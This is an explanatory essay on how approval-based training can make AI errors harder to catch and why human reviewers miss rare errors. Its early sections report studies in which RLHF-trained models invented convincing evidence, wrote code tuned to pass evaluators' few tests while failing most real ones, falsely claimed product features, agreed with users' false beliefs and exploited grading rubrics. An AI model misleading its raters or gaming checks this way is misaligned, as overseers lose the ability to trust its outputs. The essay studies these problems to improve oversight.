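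Wrongly rejecting a good answer usually does less damage than wrongly approving a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that false rejections mainly make rewards scarcer and slow learning, whereas false approvals reinforce the wrong behaviour.

A simple form of approval training collects a model's answers, keeps those that raters approve, and trains the model to imitate them. The share of each kind of answer then grows or shrinks according to its approval rate. Suppose that on a set of hard questions the model is right 30% of the time, obviously wrong 50% and plausibly wrong 20%. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 10% of the obvious errors. They also approve 90% of the plausible errors, because they cannot tell these from right answers.

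Out of 100 answers, the raters approve 27 right ones, 5 conspicuous errors and 18 plausible errors. The next model is therefore right 54% of the time, conspicuously wrong 10% and plausibly wrong 36%. After several more rounds the conspicuous errors have almost disappeared, and the model is right 60% of the time and plausibly wrong 40%. Its accuracy has doubled, yet raters now approve 36 wrong answers in every 100, up from 23.

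If the raters could catch even 30% of the plausible errors, right answers would gradually replace them. The share of plausible errors would rise to 30% after one round but fall to 16% after five. But this happens only if the model sometimes gives right answers. If it never does, training has no right answers to reward, and plausible errors become dominant.

Raters may also prefer a wrong answer to a right one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for answers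 that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also had a model draft several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of drafts increased, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others. Optimisation can therefore strengthen honesty when the reward favours correction.

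Developers cannot tell from the ratings whether raters are approving errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training with an automated checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They proved that the complete training record cannot reveal whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the checker's verdicts, and therefore the training, would be the same either way. The same argument applies to human raters who consistently approve a certain kind of error. Approval rises, but the ratings don't show whether the answers are improving or that kind of error is becoming more common.

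Moya and colleagues also found that accepted errors can reinforce themselves, because the larger their share of the accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. They do not always become more common, since learning to give right answers can also steer a model away from them.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7B on reading comprehension and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on programming, before and after RLHF.

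In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too much to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

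The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated human verdicts on this task, and the other from a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The miss rate in the table (the paper's "false positive rate") covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

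| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models' training, and on programs they spent slightly longer afterwards (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

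The wrong outputs changed much as they do in the optimisation example. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which is an easy error to notice. It also invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were consistent and the evidence supported its choice.

Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one problem, the post-RLHF program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet only the post-RLHF program passed all the evaluator's tests. The post-RLHF programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Training had favoured whatever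 passed the check, and code could pass without being polished.

The researchers then trained models with a better reward, given only for a correct answer or for passing every test. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because training had not rewarded them, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that flaws in the reward caused the effect and that RLHF does not produce it automatically.

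### The dispute over the setup

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The training program had cut the stories to about 480 tokens, so in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it.

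Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward, but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut its stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. However, if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, wrong answers may still be becoming more convincing. Only human evaluators could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

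The critics also reran only one of the three setups. In programming, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has shown how much of the effect these limits explain. According to the critics, the original team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though the paper had not mentioned it.

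The evaluators did become worse at judging these outputs, but the critique changes what that result is evidence of. The reading model could seldom find the right answer and its reward model could not recognise one, so training could reward little except persuasion. A human rater who cannot see the source is in much the same position as that reward model. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when raters approve answers they cannot check, but weak evidence about the size of the effect in well-run RLHF.

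### What other experiments found

Later work has reproduced the basic pattern in settings where the person giving approval cannot see the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B. The assistant sometimes knew whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, but the customer could see only the price. RLHF for customer satisfaction raised the share of cases in which the assistant claimed the feature was present from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed the feature was absent. Its internal probabilities suggested that its claims followed the facts less closely, although it had not become much more confused about them.

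An AI judge supplied the satisfaction ratings for that training, but people reacted similarly to a model trained this way. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 participants shopped with the help of one of two assistants. One had been trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer had seen some of the purchase's outcome. Participants at first rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% among participants who used the first assistant and 23% among those who used the second.

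A more sceptical audience does not necessarily make a model more honest. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials and rewarded them only for moving an AI juror towards conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% for models trained against a neutral juror.

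When the researchers asked one fixed version of the model to judge those inventions, it recognised the later ones more easily than the earlier ones, so they had not become subtler. Optimisation produces errors that the training audience accepts, and if that audience accepts crude inventions, other reviewers may catch them easily.

Approval training does not always make models more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model trained to imitate persuasive text changed people's attitudes more (by 0.30 standard deviations), but further training on preferences did not increase the effect. The study measured attitudes, not whether people detected errors, so it limits the general claim but does not directly contradict Wen and colleagues.

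Most of these experiments used models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. A stronger model is right more often on such tasks, so training has more right answers to reward. The danger is greater on tasks that are still too hard for the model to solve and for its raters to check. Shapira and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training.

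### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy is to reward outcomes that a developer can check, such as a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. How well this works depends on how much of the task the check covers. Wen and colleagues' better reward used a checkable outcome, but so did the reward that made their programs misleading. That reward was based on two easy tests, which the model learned to pass without solving the problem.

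Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers break quality down into a checklist, or rubric, and have an AI model grade each item. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak and a strong grader, then compared the grades with those of three leading AI models. During training, the share of newly credited items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

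A better grader could not make up for what the checklist left out. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, because most checklist items rewarded including something. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar split, in which the training score kept improving while a more expensive judge's score rose and then fell.

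Another approach is to give whoever approves the answers more information. Chandna and colleagues restored the story, and *RLHS* showed the outcome before asking for a rating. In *ContextRL* (2026), AI checkers identified more of the wrongly approved answers as they received more reference material. AI critics can also point out faults to human raters.

Developers can reward a model's reasoning as well as its result. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, people mark each step of a solution. A model trained this way solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems, substantially more than one trained on final answers alone. In the second, a "helpful" model writes correct solutions and a "sneaky" one writes flawed ones, while a weaker model learns to tell them apart. On school mathematics, this produced solutions that were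 easier to check, though somewhat less accurate. Both methods need problems with known answers or clear steps, and it is uncertain how well they transfer to medicine or law.

Penalties for particular faults work to the extent that the faults can be detected. Wei and colleagues deducted reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic that an AI judge found. This cut the number of tactics by more than half, but the models were also less persuasive than models trained without penalties. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how they argued. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

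Developers who know how often their checker errs can adjust the reward for its average error rates, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* proposes. But this adjustment treats all approved outputs alike, so it cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Moya and colleagues use audits for that, in which someone determines whether a sample of the approved answers is correct. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend. The audits have to examine approved answers because the rejected ones contain none of the errors that training rewards.

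## How rare errors come to be missed more often

The earlier selection example, in which better models and filters cut 100 errors to 26, assumed that reviewers would keep catching the same share of each kind of error, but they may not. In many experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If the effect extends to AI output, reviewers become less likely to catch a model's errors as the model improves.

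This is partly reasonable, because a doctor who vaguely remembers saying "three months" has more reason to trust the note's "one week" if the AI scribe is nearly always right. Signal detection theory shows how much the scribe's accuracy should affect the doctor's judgment.

### The best criterion for rare errors

Let x be the reviewer's suspicion in standard deviations, with the bell curve for correct outputs centred on 0 and the one for flawed outputs on d′. At any level of suspicion, the height of the flawed curve divided by the height of the correct curve is

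L(x) = e^(d′x − d′²/2)

This ratio is how many times more often a flawed output arouses that much suspicion than a correct one does. Let p be the base rate of errors. Counting only the costs of mistakes, the reviewer should flag the output when passing it has the higher expected cost:

p × L(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

That is the same as requiring L(x) to exceed a threshold, β:

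β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms gives the level of suspicion, k, above which the reviewer should flag:

k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two peaks, and ln(β)/d′ is the criterion c defined earlier. If half the outputs are flawed and the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reviewer should draw the line at the midpoint. If only 10% are flawed, there are nine correct outputs for every flawed one, so a given level of suspicion must be nine times as common among flawed outputs as among correct ones before flagging is worthwhile.

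The table shows what the best criterion achieves when misses and false alarms cost the same.

| d′ | Base rate | Criterion c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 154 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.20 | 4.5% | 0.35% | 96 |
| 1 | 1% | 4.60 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 10 |

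With a d′ of 2, the catch rate falls from 84% to 10%, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling flawed outputs from correct ones and makes the best possible use of that ability. As a result, when the model makes one-fiftieth as many errors, the number that survive review falls only to about one-ninth of what it was.

Rarity and plausibility compound each other. At a base rate of 10%, lowering d′ from 2 to 1 cuts the catch rate from 46% to under 5%. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors, 50 per 1,000 outputs instead of 100, but the remaining ones are more plausible and d′ falls from 2 to 1. The best reviewer now catches fewer than 1% of them, so halving the error rate only reduces the number that get through from 54 to about 50. As d′ approaches zero, the best criterion rises without limit, and a reviewer who wants to minimise expected losses should approve everything.

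### When a high criterion is a mistake

This changes when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. If the base rate is 1%, d′ is 2 and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the extra harm exactly offsets the rarity of errors and β is 1 again. The reviewer should then catch 84% of the errors, but would also raise 157 false alarms per 1,000 outputs, or about 19 for every error caught. A reviewer who kept the criterion suited to equal harms would raise almost no false alarms but catch only 10% of the errors, and the total harm would be nearly three times as great.

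A reviewer may settle on that criterion because it is sensible for them, even if it is bad for everyone else. The doctor who doubts a sentence spends their own time going back to the recording, usually to find that the sentence was right. If the doctor lets a wrong sentence through, the patient suffers most of the harm, perhaps months later.

The reviewer also has to estimate the base rate, and may get it badly wrong. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. With a d′ of 2, and if misses and false alarms were equally bad, a reviewer who believed the lower figure would set a criterion that catches 36% of errors, and one who believed the higher figure would catch 67%. If the true rate were 24.4%, the reviewer who believed 6.2% would find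 errors in about 9% of the notes, and might conclude that the estimate was roughly right and keep it.

### Guns, cancers and road hazards

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the problem in 2005 by having people search for targets in displays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners inspect. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the displays did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

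Researchers had known for decades that people miss rare signals when they monitor a display for a long time. In the experiments that showed this, the signal appears only briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in a screening task the image stays in view until the searcher moves on. Document review is like screening, since the error stays on the page while the reviewer reads.

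In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that people missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they required more evidence before reporting a weapon (a higher criterion), and that their ability to distinguish bags with weapons from bags without them (sensitivity) did not fall.

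Nearly every study since has found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large effect. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (d′), which differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller than the pooled average, because small studies reported the most extreme results, a common sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

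In one driving experiment, people shifted their criterion in the direction the formula recommends, but not as far. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 drivers dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether the clip contained a hazard. When half the clips did, the drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the safe clips. When 4% did, they missed 39.7% and the false alarm rate fell to 1.4%. Their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while d′ hardly changed (2.31 and 2.53). If misses and false alarms are equally bad, someone with a d′ of 2.53 who used the best criterion for a 4% base rate would miss about half the hazards.

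In a further experiment with 32 people, participants missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did. The researchers told half of them about the prevalence effect and asked them to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference.

Whether people find a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports research by Mitroff and Biggs on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see, but the result suggests that a reviewer who regularly finds an AI system's usual mistakes could still be poor at finding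 its unusual ones.

### Trained professionals

Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who in these studies were radiologists or airport security officers. In a 2013 experiment with newly trained airport screeners, Wolfe and colleagues found more misses when threats were rare. But the screeners received feedback on their answers only while threats were common, so rarity was not the only difference between the conditions.

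The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at one hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about the added cases. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

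The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The cancers were therefore visible, at least to a reader who expected to see them.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably does not explain the difference in results, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought real patients were at stake. They also explain why nobody can run the ideal experiment. Radiologists would immediately notice if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and reading enough normal mammograms in a laboratory to bring the cancer rate near 1% would take far too long.

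The extra misses in the clinic may not come entirely from a higher criterion. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The estimates are rough because they rest on 50 cancers, but we would expect sensitivity to drop if the radiologists also searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

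The same figures imply that the radiologists were already allowing for the harm of a miss. By the formula, their criterion in the clinic suited someone who considered a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, or more if they assumed the usual cancer rate of 0.3%. The steep losses in the table assume that the two errors are equally bad, so they exaggerate what happens when professionals know that a miss could be fatal. Even so, these radiologists missed nearly a third of the cancers.

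### Stopping the search too soon

In the leading account of the prevalence effect, a searcher has two thresholds. One is the criterion, and the other determines how long the searcher looks before giving up. After many displays without a target, people give up sooner and miss some targets because they never looked at them.

Eye tracking supports this second mechanism. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had 106 people look for a letter T among Ls, with feedback after every answer. When the share of displays with a T fell from 80% to 20%, people missed a larger share of the Ts and spent less time on displays without one.

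Haste may not be the whole cause. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and the miss rate stayed fairly high. They suggest that people may have started their search later instead of searching for longer, so the result does not rule out haste.

The two thresholds are hard to tell apart using catch rates and false alarm rates. A higher criterion tends to lower both rates, and so does a shorter search, because people cannot raise false alarms about things they did not look at. The distinction still matters in practice. A doctor with a high criterion reads "Blood test in one week", feels a slight doubt and lets it go. A lower criterion would not help a doctor who stops reading after the first two lines and signs, because that doctor never read the sentence.

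### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many misses in these experiments happened because people who had pressed "no target" hundreds of times pressed it again too quickly, then realised a moment later that they had seen the target. To test this, they had 20 adults search for tools among other everyday objects, and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer.

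| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct themselves made about as many misses at first as those who could not, but then corrected enough of them that rarity no longer had a significant effect. Misses made up 94.4% of their corrections.

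Slips cannot explain the driving results. Even when Kosovicheva and colleagues let drivers change each answer, the drivers missed 34.1% of the hazards at a prevalence of 4%, compared with 18.0% at 50%. The studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A hammer among fruit and toys is easy to recognise once someone has looked at it, so a searcher can know at once that the answer was wrong. Someone who sees a road hazard for only a third of a second is left with much more doubt.

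Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain much in radiology, because a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their participants answered 1,400 times at under three seconds each. By the same reasoning, slips should be rare when a lawyer reads a brief and more common when someone approves a coding agent's commands one after another. An undo button would help that person only if they could use it before the command caused damage.

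### When rarity makes people stricter

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the first, people saw 1,000 dots in colours from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became scarcer after the first 200. Their idea of blue widened, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Telling participants that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, and neither did paying them to stay consistent.

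The last of the seven studies used text. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals, deciding whether to approve each one. After 96 proposals, the researchers reduced the share of unethical ones for some participants, who then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. In signal detection terms, their criterion had fallen. If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, they would respond to a better model by flagging more of the outputs they used to accept.

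Feedback may determine whether people become more or less willing to report something as it gets rarer. Lyu and colleagues repeated the coloured-dot experiment, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each dot whether they had been right became less willing to call a dot blue, which is the usual prevalence effect. Without feedback, people became more willing. In both cases d′ stayed largely the same.

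Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people notice that they seldom say "blue" any more and suspect that they have become too strict. People who get feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often.

Rarity may increase misses less when people get no feedback on their answers. When Cox removed the feedback from the search for the letter T, 98 people did not reliably miss more targets at low prevalence, and they raised more false alarms. Without feedback on each clip, the drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, not a significant difference, and their criterion did not fall. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity matters in real work, where people seldom learn at once whether they were right.

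But some experiments found the usual effect without giving feedback. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses still tripled among people who could not correct their answers. However, Fleck and Mitroff announced before each set of displays whether targets would be common or rare. Perhaps people become conservative when they are confident that targets are rare, and feedback is one way to make them confident. A general notice is not always enough, because Kosovicheva and colleagues also told their drivers that hazards would be "relatively rare".

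Reviewers of AI output get only partial feedback. A programmer who doubts a line of code and tests it soon finds out if the doubt was unfounded. If the programmer passes a bad line, the failure may appear months later, to someone else, or never. Such reviewers learn of most of their false alarms but few of their misses, and if Lyu and colleagues' account is right, this should make them flag less. When Kosovicheva and colleagues instead told drivers only about their misses, the effect of rarity shrank, with miss rates of 25.6% for rare hazards and 16.1% for common ones. None of these experiments gave people feedback on false alarms alone.

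Widening the idea of what counts as an error also helps mainly with borderline cases, such as a summary that is slightly too optimistic. The wrong date for a blood test is clearly an error, but a reviewer would still pass it if nothing about it aroused suspicion.

### Why a majority vote can make things worse

An organisation worried about missed errors might ask several people to check each output and go with the majority. This works when each person is more likely than not to be right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how rarity can make that condition fail.

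Their first study reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. In one experiment, 39 students saw sets with 25%, 50% or 75% blast cells. In the other, 57 students saw sets with 50% blast cells and sets with either 10% or 90%. The students knew the proportion before each set and received no feedback during the main part of either experiment. To imitate a crowd, the researchers randomly drew seven students' answers to each image, took the majority answer, and repeated this 100 times.

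Majority voting reduced both misses and false alarms in most conditions. But when 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority vote missed more. When 90% were blasts, voting increased false alarms instead.

The arithmetic is simple if every reviewer has the same chance, q, of catching an error and they judge independently. A majority of three catches it when all three do or when exactly two do:

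q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

The formula gives a value larger than q when q is above one half and smaller when q is below it. With q at 48.9%, it gives 48.4%, so the miss rate rises from 51.1% to about 51.6%. The same calculation for other miss rates shows how the gap widens with more reviewers.

| One reviewer misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
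| 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |

The harm in the blood-cell study was small because the students' accuracy was only just below one half. For an error plausible enough to fool 70% of reviewers, a majority vote of seven reviewers would be much worse than a single opinion. It would also look more reliable, since several people would have agreed that the output was correct.

The majority rule causes some of the misses. If one flag were enough to hold an output back, seven independent reviewers who each missed 51.1% of errors would together miss fewer than 1%, but a false alarm from any one of them would also hold an output back. Epping and colleagues then tested changes to the feedback and the answer format, which reduced the misses. They warn that without such changes, labels with too many misses pass the same bias on to any model trained on them.

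### Evidence from text and code

Nearly all of this research used images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists tasks in which researchers have found the effect, including ones involving letter displays, driving hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions, but none involving documents.

The closest test with text used email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with cyberattacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes the human operator more likely to fall for the rest. At the 1% rate, each person saw only about three attacks, so an individual's catch rate is only a rough estimate.

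Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that a low rate of phishing can influence how people classify emails. Their participants were overconfident and did not find the task difficult, yet they detected phishing at close to chance levels, so the study provides little evidence about how rarity affects someone with a good source to check against.

Phishing also differs from AI error in that an attacker designs the message to deceive, and the reader can often expose it by examining the sender's address or the link. Reviewing an AI draft usually means checking many claims against records or real-world facts, which takes longer and gives the reviewer more chances to stop early. Rarity could therefore have a larger effect on the review of AI drafts than of emails, but nobody has measured the difference.

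Lijo's study of financial briefs comes closer to the task, but its reviewer, which checked less when told to expect fewer errors, was an AI model. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people, following 36 participants as they oversaw coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and their confidence stayed about the same however many defects they caught. They missed these defects because their checks could not reveal them, so the misses are not evidence of a prevalence effect. But they suggest how one might begin, because each inadequate test the code passes gives the programmer another reason to think defects are rare.

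*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a wider gap between research and practice, in which most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial checking tasks. For rare errors, the gap probably exists partly because studying them takes so much time. A researcher who wanted each participant to see 20 planted errors at a base rate of 1% would need 2,000 outputs per person, which would take about 67 hours to read at two minutes each.

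## How attention declines during review

Nobody could read 2,000 outputs over 67 hours with steady attention, and attention may slip within a single afternoon of checking. People detect less as a monitoring session continues, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It can add to the misses that rarity causes, because monitors are usually watching for something uncommon.

### Mackworth's clock

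In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He devised a test, published in 1948, in which people watched a pointer move round a plain white dial, one step each second. About every two minutes the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it.

Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that people missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who rested for half an hour after the first recovered fully.

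In another version, participants also had to listen for a telephone call. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and the caller told them to try harder. The experimenter had told a different group to be on high alert and expect more skips when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone. The aircraft did so after an hour, but the warning made no difference. The call may therefore have worked because it interrupted the task, regardless of what the caller said. Klein and Feltmate (2025) interpret the result this way in *The vigilance decrement*.

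### What makes the decline steep

Speed and memory load both affect how attention declines. In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman that Klein and Feltmate describe, some people listened to bursts of noise for one that contained a tone. Others listened to tones for one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Over 45 minutes, catch rates and false alarm rates fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell targets from other sounds, fell only when people had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate.

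A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found much more widespread losses of sensitivity, with an average effect size of 0.71. When people compared a physical feature such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss still rose with speed, from almost nothing at the slowest rates to 1.0 at the fastest. Only 39 of the conditions used digits, letters or other symbols, which are closer to what a reviewer reads.

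Attention can start to decline within five minutes in demanding tasks. The decline can be worse when targets are rare. In one early experiment, people needed stronger evidence to report a target as time went on, and this increase was larger when targets were less common.

### Why detection falls

The most popular explanation for declining attention is that keeping watch uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so the watcher processes each item less well. Resource-control theory holds that the supply stays the same, but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts as self-control weakens. On motivational accounts, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and gradually come to prefer the alternatives.

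Watchers may also report fewer targets over time because they expected too many at first and are learning the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation.

These explanations predict different changes in the data. The table includes the lapse rate, the share of items on which a person is not paying attention at all and so gives an answer that doesn't depend on the item.

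| Explanation | Expected change during the session |
|---|---|
| Mental resources run out | d′ falls, even on items the person attends to |
| Attention drifts to other thoughts | d′ falls if attention is divided; the lapse rate rises if it leaves the task completely |
| The task no longer seems worth the effort | As for drifting attention, but more interest or reward should reverse it |
| The person learns that targets are rare | The criterion rises and d′ stays the same |

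Mackworth's watchers did better immediately after the telephone call, even though it gave them no rest. They must have had resources left, which counts against the simplest version of the depletion theory. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline. They conclude that no single theory accounts for all of it.

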